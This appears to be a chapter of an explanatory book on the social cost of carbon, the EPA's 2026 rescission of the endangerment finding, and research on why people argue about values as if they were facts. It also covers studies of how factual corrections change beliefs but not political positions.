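The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. A rule that costs $30 for every tonne it prevents would pass if the estimate were $50 and fail if it were $7.

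The American government's estimate of the harm from carbon emissions in 2020 fell by about six-sevenths after a change of policy in 2017. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared the estimates from before and after the change. Both came from the same economic models with a 3% discount rate. The later one was lower because it counted only damage inside the United States, not because anyone had discovered that warming would do less harm.

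Whether an American agency should count a lost harvest in Bangladesh is a question of value. But even a voter who cares only about Americans may find the domestic figure of $7 too low. Resources for the Future objected that it ignored damage that spreads from one region to another, and the chance that other countries will cut emissions if the United States does. If each tonne that Americans cut led other countries to cut another, Americans would avoid the damage from both. How other governments will respond is a factual question that is hard to answer.

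The official figure has moved a long way with changes in who and what it counts.

| Estimate | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Whose damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, before 2017 | 50 | 3% | everyone's |
| United States, from 2017 | 7 | 3% | Americans' only |
| Germany, 2016 | 218 | falls over time | everyone's, with a weighting for disproportionate harm |
| United States, 2023 | 190 | 2% | everyone's |

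The rows are not strictly comparable, because they are in different years' dollars and the 2023 estimate came from newer models. In the EPA's 2023 report, though, changing only the discount rate moved the estimate from $190 to $120 at 2.5% and to $340 at 1.5%.

An estimate that includes everyone's damage may not weight everyone equally. The 2023 estimate added up what each person would pay to avoid the damage, so the same harm could count for less if it fell on a poor person, who can pay less. German officials gave extra weight to some losses, much as resident D did in the town with the flood barrier.

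The United States now has no standard figure. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group that had maintained it. His Executive Order 14154 described the calculation as politicised and poorly grounded in science. In May, the White House official Jeffrey Clark instructed agencies, in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions only where the law plainly required it, and then to count only domestic effects. According to Argus Media, Clark wrote in the memo that such cases would be "few to none". He gave mainly factual reasons and, according to Friedman, even listed as uncertain whether greenhouse gases from human activity are changing the climate at all.

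The new policy was still in force in late 2026. When the EPA proposed to repeal carbon limits for power plants in June 2025, it put no money value on the climate damage (Chemnick 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). The final repeal took effect on 16 November 2026. The EPA expects it to save $160 billion (GAO, *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has sued. In *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, its staff members Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) accuse the agency of hiding $2.2 trillion behind that figure.

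The economist at the Center on Global Energy Policy agrees with the administration that the number should go, but points out that leaving a harm out of a sum has the same effect as counting it as zero, and that great uncertainty about a harm is not a reason to think it is zero. The economist thinks that the models can produce almost any figure if someone swaps one reasonable assumption for another, and that governments could set climate targets without such a figure, as the United Kingdom has done since 2009. Governments would still have to judge how much harm to accept and at what cost, but without a single number, people might find it easier to see that someone has made that judgement.

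### Who should pay?

Which country is most responsible for climate change depends on how emissions are counted. In 2021, China emitted the most greenhouse gas in total, followed by the United States, the European Union and India. Per person, the order was the United States, the European Union, China and India. The United States has emitted the most carbon dioxide in history. Emissions records can't settle whether a country's share of the cost should depend on its total emissions, its emissions per person, its past emissions or its wealth.

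In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 40,000 people in 20 countries. When asked how to fund green infrastructure, respondents tended to choose higher taxes on the wealthiest, or a carbon tax, over more public debt or cuts in social spending.

### What divides the public

In most of the countries, fewer than 10% of those respondents denied that climate change exists, though about 12% did in Australia, France and the United States. At least three-quarters in every country called it an important problem. But only 37% in high-income countries and 59% in middle-income ones supported a carbon tax that returned its revenue equally to everyone.

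Dechezleprêtre and colleagues asked the same people what they expected each policy to do and then calculated how much of the variation in support each belief could explain.

| Belief | Share of the variation in support |
|---|---|
| My own household would lose | 14.5% |
| The policies would reduce emissions | 14.0% |
| The policies would reduce pollution | 10.1% |
| People on low incomes would lose | 8.3% |
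| The consequences of climate change are worrying | 4.2% |
| Climate change is real and people are causing it | 2.0% |

Knowledge of how the climate works predicted people's views on policy poorly, probably because so many respondents already accepted the basics. Their factual beliefs about what a policy would achieve and who would lose from it predicted those views much better. In the survey by Fuchs and colleagues, by contrast, economists' values predicted their positions better than their estimates did. The two results may be compatible, because a value that nearly everyone shares can't explain why people differ. If most respondents dislike policies that hurt the poor, they will disagree about a policy because they expect it to hurt different people. The climate survey also measured beliefs about policies in much more detail than it measured values, which may help explain why beliefs were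 the better predictor.

Support for a carbon tax depended on how governments would use the revenue. In high-income countries, 63% backed a carbon tax that paid for environmental infrastructure, 54% backed one that gave the money to the poorest households, and 37% backed one that cut corporate taxes. All three taxes would make polluting more expensive, but they would help different people.

People may also adjust their expectations to fit a position they already hold. To test this, the researchers surveyed another 1,000 Americans and paid some of them for correct answers about climate change and the effects of policies. The payments hardly changed the answers, and the link between beliefs and support stayed the same. This suggests respondents were not just giving answers that suited their side, though people can also sincerely believe what suits them.

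The videos in the main study are better evidence of cause and effect, because respondents were assigned to them at random. Some watched a video on what climate change would do to their country, and others watched one on how three climate policies work and whom they affect. The climate video made people more willing to sign a petition or give money to fight deforestation, but it had little effect on their views on policy. The policy video raised support for those policies.

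#### A tax that most people would have gained from

France is a clearer case, because researchers could compare what people expected from a carbon tax with what would have happened. In late 2018 the "yellow vest" protests, which began over fuel prices, led the French government to abandon planned rises in its carbon tax. A few months later, Douenne and Fabre surveyed more than 3,000 people for *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022). They described a tax of €50 a tonne that would add €0.11 to a litre of petrol and pay every adult €110 a year. Counting petrol alone, an adult who used fewer than 1,000 litres a year would gain money.

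Douenne and Fabre surveyed French people about a carbon tax whose revenue would be paid back equally to all adults. 70% of respondents rejected the plan and 10% approved. Using data on household budgets, Douenne and Fabre estimated that 70% of households would gain money from it, but only 14% of respondents thought that theirs would. 17% thought it would reduce pollution and fight climate change.

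Correcting these beliefs would have changed many votes. To find out how many, the researchers offered versions of the plan that paid only people below a certain income. They chose the cut-off at random, so two people with the same income could differ in whether they would get the money. Being convinced that they would gain made people about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax, and being convinced that it would reduce emissions made them about 40 points more likely.

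People who were told they would gain from the tax tended to dismiss the news, especially if they already opposed it, while those told they would lose revised their beliefs correctly. So pessimism led people to oppose the tax, which in turn kept them pessimistic. Some of this may have been reasonable distrust. People whom earlier fuel taxes left poorer have reason to doubt that the cheque will keep coming, and a forecast based on household budgets doesn't address that doubt.

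### A dispute among people who accept the science

In October 2025, shortly before a United Nations climate conference in Brazil, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published a memo that set off an argument among people who all accept that humans are warming the planet. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Gates (2025) called climate change serious but rejected a "doomsday view" of it. He urged governments to put human welfare at the centre of their climate strategies and not to fund those strategies by cutting money for health and development.

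When asked to choose between ending malaria and preventing a tenth of a degree of warming, Gates told reporters, "I'll let the temperature go up 0.1 degree to get rid of malaria." This is an unusually clear statement of how much he values one against the other. Much of the quarrel was about whether anyone faces that choice. None of the critics McDermott quotes said they would choose the tenth of a degree, and the climate scientist Kristie Ebi thoroughly agreed that the negotiations should focus on health and well-being.

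Gates said that a project costing several million dollars and preventing 10,000 tonnes of emissions "just doesn't make the cut" for aid money. If it cost $3 million, it would prevent emissions at $300 a tonne. That is more than the EPA's 2023 estimate of $190 in damage per tonne, so the project would not be worth its cost, but it would be worth it at the $340 the EPA calculated with a discount rate of 1.5%. Gates, however, was comparing the project with vaccines. He said that Gavi, a vaccine programme his foundation helped to start, could save a life for a little over $1,000, so the same $3 million would save nearly 3,000 people. If the money could go to either, the vaccines look clearly better at almost any discount rate.

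In a discussion reproduced in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather said that the world spends about $2 trillion a year on clean energy, most of it in middle-income countries, and that cutting this would not send more money to vaccines. He granted that some of the money now spent on reducing emissions in the poorest countries might do more good if it went to adaptation or disease. Where he and Gates are talking about the same money, they may hardly disagree.

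Katharine Hayhoe, another climate scientist, objected to a different factual assumption. She said Gates treated climate change as one more bucket at the end of a line, after poverty, hunger and disease, when it is a hole in all the other buckets because warming makes those problems worse. She added that anyone who does see climate as a separate bucket can reasonably ask why they should give it priority. That comes close to naming a crux, because Hayhoe would have less reason to disagree with Gates if evidence showed that warming would worsen hunger and disease by much less than the money spent on limiting it could reduce them directly. He could answer with the Chicago projection that economic growth will more than halve the deaths, and she could ask how far warming will slow that growth.

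Gates sometimes argued as if his critics had different values. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist who took part in the discussion, complained that Gates had publicly asked whether climate scientists and activists cared about people at all. All four scientists on the panel had talked about human suffering.

Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton University did raise a question of value. He accepted human well-being as the main aim of policy but asked about the natural world, where he said climate change is already "wreaking havoc". He may be concerned partly because people depend on nature for food and clean water. But if he also thinks a species is worth saving even when nobody will ever miss it, he and Gates could agree on how many deaths warming will cause and still want to spend the money differently.

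## Why are value disagreements argued as if they were factual?

Michael Oppenheimer openly raised a question of value when he asked about the natural world, but most of the people arguing over Gates's memo talked about costs, deaths and degrees of warming. People often have a good reason to argue about facts, because a factual claim can persuade someone who does not share their values. For example, a union representative who thinks workers deserve a better life may tell the company that higher pay would stop people quitting, which the company can act on even if it doesn't care about the workers.

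But the representative may have picked the argument about quitting after deciding what wage to demand. In that case, if a study showed that higher pay did not affect how many people quit, the representative would look for another argument and demand the same wage. Researchers have several explanations for why people argue over evidence that would not change their position, and these differ on whether people believe the factual claims they make.

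### When a moral view changes a factual belief

People who think the death penalty is wrong in itself usually also think that it fails to deter murder, though the first belief doesn't imply the second. Someone could believe that executions prevent murders and that the state still must not kill, but then they would have to accept some preventable murders to keep to their principle. In 2013 the psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto proposed that people often avoid this kind of discomfort by adjusting their beliefs about consequences until the act they think wrong also seems useless or harmful.

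Liu and Ditto first looked at invented dilemmas, in which one person has to die to save several, and at real disputes, including capital punishment. In both, the more strongly people judged an act to be immoral in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. Those correlations could also arise because people condemn acts they expect to do harm. So Liu and Ditto gave another group essays arguing that capital punishment is morally right or wrong in itself. The essays contained no information about its consequences, but they still changed readers' beliefs about its harms and benefits.

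In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018) use "factualization" to mean constructing factual-looking justifications for a moral view, which they think makes a moral intuition feel more objective. "Capital punishment is wrong because death row costs too much" resembles "sugary drinks are unhealthy because they cause diabetes", and both can prompt people to look up the numbers.

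People can be just as selective with moral principles. Ringel and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save 100 musicians. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a white man to save the Harlem Jazz Orchestra than a black man to save the New York Philharmonic, and those who spared the black man said that killing is never justified. In a related study, conservatives were more forgiving of civilian deaths when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did. Looking for facts that support a conclusion may be part of a wider habit of looking for reasons that support it.

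#### Thinking about a value

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, tested whether merely thinking about a value can shift factual beliefs. In January 2020, they ran an online experiment with 1,863 Americans chosen to represent the country. In the main comparison, which involved 760 of them, about half rated how likely six factual claims were to be true. The others first said how far they agreed with six moral claims on the same subjects, then rated the same factual claims. For example, they considered whether people should be free to migrate between countries before judging whether all countries benefit economically from the free movement of labour. Neither group received any new information.

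The table shows average beliefs on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher number means stronger belief in claims that support positions common on the left. "Left" and "right" mean left or right of the average participant.

| Participants | Rated only the factual claims | Rated the moral claims first |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.59 | 3.67 |
| Right | 3.32 | 3.20 |
| Gap | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Thinking about values widened the gap by about three-quarters, because each side moved towards the beliefs common on its own side. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the sample as a whole showed no clear change. Grouping people by party or by their 2016 vote gave similar results.

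The effect is small, a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and it did not change how much people gave to related charities. Barron and colleagues had predicted that the two sides would move apart, but they had not specified in advance the exact analysis that showed it. Their prediction that beliefs would spread out more on the more divisive issues failed. They chose claims on which scientists have no clear consensus, because these leave people more room to believe what suits them, and none of the claims concerned the climate.

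Nobody paid the participants for accuracy, so some may have changed their answers without changing their beliefs. Others may have remembered more of the evidence they had heard from their own side, which is a mistake only if they forgot the other side's evidence. Still, the experiment shows that at least some of the influence runs from values to factual beliefs, a question that Fuchs and colleagues' survey of economists left open.

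A financial motive did not have the same effect. Another group learned, while answering, that they would have to divide $3 between themselves and each charity, which gave them a reason to play down the causes the charities served. Their beliefs and values were still much the same as those of people who did not know about the donations. Barron and colleagues suggest that people may care more about their identity than about a small amount of money.

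### Beliefs as signs of loyalty

The legal scholar Dan Kahan explains the importance of identity differently. One person's opinion about global warming has almost no effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect how their friends, colleagues or fellow churchgoers treat them. Holding the group's usual belief then benefits that person even if the belief is false. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome.

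In 2012 Kahan and colleagues reported a survey of 1,540 American adults in which the people with the most scientific knowledge and the best grasp of numbers were the most divided about climate change. If people disagreed because they did not understand the science, this group should have been the least divided. Among those who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility, people who knew more were less worried about the climate. Among those who favoured equality and community, people who knew more were slightly more worried.

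The survey could not show why. In a later experiment, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results. For some participants, the results were about a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The number 223 makes the cream look effective, but the rash improved in only 75% of those who used it, compared with 84% of those who did not. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime fell or rose, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

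People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, whichever answer was right. On the gun question, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan argues that people stop at the obvious answer when they like it, and use their skill to look for a better one when they don't.

Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed results. One early attempt failed to find that numerical skill increased the bias, and Kahan and Ellen Peters responded in 2017 with their own replication, *Rumors of the 'Non-Replication' of the 'Motivated Numeracy Effect' Are Greatly Exaggerated*. An Australian study then found the effect with figures about climate change. But a preregistered replication in 2021 did not, and in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American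 probability sample.

The pattern in the 2012 survey is better supported. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in other national data that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more polarised on climate change, evolution and stem cell research. Together, these studies make it likely that knowledgeable people are more sharply divided on some topics. It is much less certain that skill with numbers makes people better at fooling themselves.

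What a belief signals about someone also depends on where they live. In 2018 Matthew Hornsey and colleagues found that the link between ideology and climate scepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in the 24 other countries they studied. Kahan's account would lead us to expect this where the parties have taken opposite sides. It would also happen if Americans on the left and right simply heard different things about the climate from people they trusted.

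### Disliking the remedy

People may doubt that a problem exists because they dislike what others want to do about it. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion". In one experiment, participants read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and a proposed remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it was the free market and new green technology, 55% agreed. The remedy made little difference to Democrats.

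Similarly, when looser gun laws were proposed as a remedy for violent burglaries, liberals who favoured strict gun control played down how often those burglaries happen. Both results come from small experiments, with 120 to 188 participants, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

How much the planet will warm does not depend on whether anyone likes a carbon tax. Someone can accept a warming forecast and still oppose the tax because they do not want a more powerful government, and that position is openly based on values. But they must then admit that they would leave a serious problem partly unsolved, and they can avoid admitting this by disputing the forecast.

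A more charitable reading is that people may reject a factual claim because they distrust its source. If a man who sells water filters tells you that your water is contaminated, you have reason to discount the warning, because he might have said the same about clean water. A Republican who reads that warming calls for more regulation may likewise suspect that the forecast comes from people who wanted more regulation anyway. The suspicion might be wrong, but it would be a factual belief about the source rather than a disguised value.

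### Answers that people do not believe

Some people give survey answers that they know are false. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. John Bullock and colleagues suspected that many people gave these answers to support their party rather than because they believed them. In experiments reported in 2015, they offered some participants small payments for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", it shrank by about 80%.

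The extra effect of paying participants for "don't know" answers suggests that many of them had no firm belief and guessed in their party's favor. For them, arguing about the facts was only a way of showing which side they were on.

Later work found less cheerleading. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let participants search for information before answering, and reported in 2021 that payment reduced the differences between the parties only modestly and did not stop people from choosing sources that suited their side. Payment also hardly changed Americans' answers about climate policy in a study by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues. Cheerleading probably explains more of the partisan gap on some questions than on others, and on climate policy most of the gap seems to be sincere.

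### Trusting different sources

Even if the beliefs are sincere, they need not come from bias. James Druckman and Mary McGrath reviewed the evidence on climate opinions in 2019 and argued that much of it fits another explanation equally well. A typical study shows that people on the left and right react differently to the same message. That would happen if each side wanted to believe what suits it, but also if everyone wanted only the truth and trusted different scientists, newspapers and politicians.

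Hardly anyone measures the planet's temperature themselves, so people have to rely on others' measurements. Like Peter, who thought the river inspector was corrupt, a person who distrusts climate scientists can dismiss their reports without making any mistake in reasoning. To distinguish this kind of dismissal from bias, a researcher would have to know whom people trusted beforehand and whether that trust was reasonable, which few studies have measured.

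The two explanations predict different things about what would change someone's mind. If a source they trust reports that people are warming the planet, a person who wants the truth should reconsider, while a person protecting a conclusion should start to doubt the source. Michael Thaler designed an experiment around this difference. According to Barron and colleagues, he gave people news from which an unbiased reasoner should have learned nothing about whether its source was reliable. They still tended to trust the news more when it agreed with their party, so trust can be a product of bias.

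Trust in sources also does not easily explain the experiments that gave people no facts. Liu and Ditto's essays did not cover whether executions deter crime, and Barron and colleagues gave people only a question to think about. Both studies changed factual beliefs, but in controlled settings, and the changes were small in the larger study. The gap outside the laboratory is much wider. A 2017 Pew poll cited by Ringel and colleagues found that 92% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of global warming. People's sources could account for a good deal of that gap, but no one has a reliable estimate of how much.

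Ringel and colleagues point out that, either way, if you are certain a claim is true and someone else is equally certain it is false, it is hard not to think them stupid or dishonest. Two people who disagreed openly about a value might at least understand each other.

### Why officials prefer factual arguments

Institutions can give people a reason to argue about facts even if nobody's beliefs are biased. For example, agencies that limit toxic chemicals have to decide what to assume when the data run out and how much risk is acceptable. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the American law professor Wendy Wagner argued that agencies regularly present the resulting limits as if science had determined them.

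Officials have several incentives to present value choices as scientific findings. Judges who lack scientific training are reluctant to overrule an agency on a technical question, and in 1983 the Supreme Court told courts to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A limit that appears to follow from the data also protects officials and elected politicians from blame, because people who object to it must find a mistake in the toxicology before they can argue about how many illnesses are too many. Wagner thought some officials present their choices this way deliberately and others do not notice where the science stops.

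In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued that nature is so complicated that each side can find true facts to support its position. A geneticist who studies a modified crop and an ecologist who studies the field around it may reach different conclusions without either making an error, and those conclusions may suit different values. More research can then give both sides more evidence to argue with. Sarewitz concluded that people need to bring the dispute over values into the open and settle it politically before science can help.

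His argument explains why some disputes get longer as the evidence grows, but the order he recommends won't always work. People often can't tell whether their values conflict until they know the facts. For example, residents C and D of the town with the flood barrier would have voted the same way at most estimates of the river's risk. Research has also ended some disputes. In most of the countries that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed, few people still denied that climate change exists.

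### The endangerment finding

American climate regulation shows how a law can turn a policy dispute into an argument about science. Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit emissions from new vehicles if it judges that they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2003 the agency declined to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because it preferred other ways of dealing with them.

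The Supreme Court rejected this in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that the gases were air pollutants and that the agency had to make a scientific judgement about them, whether or not it thought regulation was wise (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026, *Eliminating the Foundation*). In 2009 the EPA judged that the gases endangered people. This "endangerment finding" became the basis of its limits on emissions from cars and trucks, and the agency later built on it to regulate power plants and oil wells.

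Congress had already made the value judgment that government should limit dangerous pollution. Once the EPA had found a danger, an administration that thought the limits cost too much could drop them only by disputing the finding or the law.

In August 2025 the EPA did both when it proposed to rescind the finding. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over global warming. Alternatively, it argued that the science was too uncertain, relying on the sceptical report the Department of Energy had commissioned from five scientists. The National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence and found the harm from greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute". According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, a federal court ruled in January 2026 that the Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views.

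On 12 February 2026, the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding without the scientific argument. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* that President Trump, announcing the decision, called climate change "a giant scam" and said the finding had no basis in fact, though neither claim appeared in the rule.

| Question | 2009 finding | 2025 proposal | 2026 rule |
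|---|---|---|---|
| Do greenhouse gases endanger people? | yes | too uncertain | not decided |
| Do American vehicles emit enough to matter? | yes | no | no |
| Does section 202(a) cover global warming? | yes | no | no |

#### The EPA's reasons and its critics

According to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), Congress wrote section 202(a) to address pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and only Congress can decide how the country should respond to global warming. The Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science behind the 2009 finding but did not base the decision on a new scientific finding. The agency called it unnecessary and inappropriate to settle the scientific questions, according to *Regulatory Reset*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

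The agency also cited futility as a reason, saying that even eliminating greenhouse gas emissions from every vehicle in the United States would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes this as a separate basis for the decision.

Critics say the scientific dispute remains. Kranz and colleagues argue that the rule rests on a scientific conclusion, that vehicle emissions are too small to matter. They also quote the rule's description of the causal links in climate change as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted". McNamara (2026), in *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal*, makes the same charge for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is suing the agency. She asks how the EPA could conclude that the vehicles make no real difference to the climate after telling people that their comments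 on climate science were outside the scope of the rule.

The effect of vehicle emissions on temperature is a scientific question, as the critics say, but even if both sides accepted the same figure, they could disagree about whether it was too small to matter. In its 2009 finding, the EPA put the vehicles' share at 4.3% of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions and admitted that this was less than it would usually require for a local pollutant. It decided that contributors to a global problem "must do their part" anyway. The Supreme Court had already called the contribution from American vehicles meaningful and remarked that agencies usually reduce large problems gradually.

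About 23 sources of that size would produce nearly all the world's emissions. If each were too small to regulate, nobody would have to cut emissions. A defender of the 2026 rule can answer that the EPA controls only one of the 23, and that Americans would pay for cuts that achieve little unless others follow. The two sides disagree partly about how other governments would respond and partly about whether someone should do their share when others may not.

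A change can also be too small for thermometers to detect and still do a lot of damage, because it affects so many people. American road vehicles emit more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A billion tonnes does $190 billion of damage by the EPA's 2023 estimate, but $7 billion by the first Trump administration's, which counted only damage to Americans. Whether the emissions have a "material" impact therefore depends partly on whose losses count.

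#### What the change of argument shows about motive

The EPA dropped its scientific argument and reached the same decision, so the decision did not depend on that argument. The argument may still have been sincere, because the legal argument had been the main one since 2025, and someone who sincerely holds two sufficient reasons can drop one of them.

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that the EPA probably thought its scientific claims would be vulnerable in court, after the response from scientists and the ruling against the Department of Energy. That would have been a reason to remove the claims whether officials believed them, doubted them or had never cared either way. The President, the Administrator and the lawyers who drafted the rule may also have had different reasons for wanting it.

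A second case makes the legal reasoning look more like a matter of convenience, though it doesn't show what anyone believes about the climate. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for damages from climate change, and the companies took the case to the Supreme Court. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, reported that the Justice Department backed the companies by arguing that state courts must not "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator" of greenhouse gas emissions. Meanwhile, the EPA was saying it had no authority to regulate those emissions from vehicles. The Department noted in a footnote that the EPA had not yet rescinded its finding for power plants.

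Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Chemnick that the Department could still argue that the Constitution leaves interstate and international matters to the federal government, whether or not it acts on them, but that this argument was now weaker. The two positions make sense together if the aim is to spare industry both regulation and lawsuits. They could also come from lawyers making the best available argument in each case, as lawyers ordinarily do.

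Health and environmental groups, 24 states and a group of young people are among those challenging the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 5 October 2026 the court refused to suspend the rule during the case or to pause the case while the EPA dealt with requests to reconsider, according to Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. By late November the court had not ruled on whether the rescission was lawful.

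The judges could decide that question without saying anything about the climate. If they accept the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, future administrations would also lose the power to limit greenhouse gases under it, however strong the evidence of harm became.

### When campaigners say that science decides

People who want more climate action also present values as facts. McNamara ends her criticism of the EPA by saying that science has never been more certain about the costs of climate change, or about "the magnitude of action required" to get from where we are to "where we need to be". Scientists can estimate how fast emissions must fall to reach a given temperature target, but choosing the target also requires a value judgement.

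The same thing happened to a 2018 IPCC report. It found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and to reach net zero around 2050. For a limit of 2°C, the figures were about 25% and around 2070. Both findings are conditional on the chosen limit, but campaigners often shortened the 1.5°C finding to the claim that science requires the world to halve its emissions by 2030. Someone could accept every number in the report, including its estimates of how much worse the damage would be at 2°C, and still prefer the slower cuts.

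This shorthand does little harm among people who share the goal. If two ministers have both promised to keep warming to 1.5°C, one can reasonably tell the other that science requires faster emissions cuts, just as a doctor can tell a patient who wants to live that he needs an operation. It misleads people who have not accepted the goal, because it suggests that anyone who rejects the policy must also reject the science. If Campbell and Kay are right about solution aversion, some of those people will reject the science because they dislike the policy.

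Campaigners have the same incentives that Wagner found among officials. "The science demands it" sounds less like a personal preference than "I think we owe this to our grandchildren", and it is harder to dismiss as one opinion among many. But some arguments are openly about values. Ringel and colleagues note that politicians also use moral language that treats some values as non-negotiable, and they quote Al Gore calling it immoral not to do one's part on climate change. Campaigners may choose whichever kind of argument their audience is more likely to accept.

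### Calling a factual question a matter of opinion

People make the opposite mistake when the facts are against them. In 2015 Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported an experiment in which 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage read supposed scientific findings that agreed or disagreed with their position. People on both sides were more likely to say the issue was a matter of moral opinion rather than fact when the findings went against them, and more likely to say their view rested on facts when the findings supported them.

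Same-sex marriage is partly a moral question, so people who called it one had a point. But their answer depended on which findings they had read, so it wasn't based only on the nature of the question. In Mettler and Mondak's survey, partisans similarly tended to label claims that suited the other side as opinions. Evidence can't refute a claim that is only an opinion, so the label is useful to someone who is losing an argument about evidence.

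The mistake can also be innocent. Climate policy is so divisive that people may assume every question about it is political, including whether a carbon tax would reduce emissions. Few French respondents in Douenne and Fabre's survey expected the tax to do so. Anyone who regards that expectation as just a political opinion has no reason to find out what happened to emissions in countries that already have a carbon tax.

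## What changes when people are given the facts?

People often don't look for evidence that bears on their political opinions, but researchers can give it to them and see what changes. A correction may change a factual belief, such as how many immigrants people think live in a country. It may also change the policy position they defend with it, such as how many more immigrants the country should admit. In most experiments, the belief changes more than the position.

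Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one survey they put the foreign-born share at 28%, when it was 12%. People who guess more accurately also tend to view immigration more favourably, so exaggerated estimates might increase opposition to it. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) tested this in seven survey experiments over 11 years, reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*. Typically, they told a randomly chosen group that the Census Bureau had counted about 12 immigrants in every 100 people, and told another group nothing.

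The information changed people's factual beliefs. In one experiment, which Sides described on the political science site Good Authority, estimates fell by 6 points among people who only read the figure and by 11 points among those whose guesses the researchers explicitly corrected. But people's views on immigration did not consistently change.

Four of the experiments, described in a 2016 draft by Hopkins and colleagues, show why repeating them mattered. People rated how many immigrants the country should admit, from 1 (many more) to 5 (many fewer). In 2006, those who only guessed the figure averaged 3.51, and those who guessed and then learned the right answer averaged 3.74, so the correction seemed to make people less welcoming. In 2008, people who read the correct figure averaged 3.53, against 3.83 for those who only guessed, so the facts seemed to make people more welcoming. When the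 researchers combined two larger experiments from 2010, the difference between reading the figure and guessing was 0.10, small enough to be due to chance.

### Fact-checks and candidates

In his speech to the Republican convention in 2016, Donald Trump implied that violent crime was soaring. FBI figures showed that the rate had fallen by about half since 1991. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, gave about 4,200 people one of five articles. One was about birdwatching, and the others reported Trump's claims, either alone or with a fact-check citing the FBI. In two of the versions with a fact-check, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, disputed the FBI's figures, and in one of these he also said the FBI could not be trusted.

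Trump's supporters accepted much of the correction. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that crime had risen a lot, those in one of the two samples averaged 4.17 without the fact-check and 3.31 with it. Manafort's objections weakened the effect, leaving the average at about 3.6. The supporters also rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it included the fact-check, even though their beliefs had moved towards what it reported. Their opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

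A second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate, when Trump said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Some viewers then read that unemployment had fallen in both states, and their beliefs about it became more accurate whichever candidate they supported. Five days later, Trump's supporters who had read the correction were less likely to think he had won the debate, but just as likely to say they would vote for him.

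Voters can reasonably keep supporting a candidate after learning that the candidate exaggerated. Their support depends on many beliefs and values, and a voter who already expects politicians to exaggerate learns little from another example.

Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They ran eight experiments with 17,681 people during the last two months of the 2020 US presidential campaign, testing 21 false claims then in circulation and PolitiFact's fact-checks of them. On a 100-point scale, reading a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on average, and reading the fact-check afterwards lowered belief by 10.5. The effect on people's feelings towards the politicians and groups involved was less than a quarter of a point, also on a 100-point scale.

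### What became of the backfire effect

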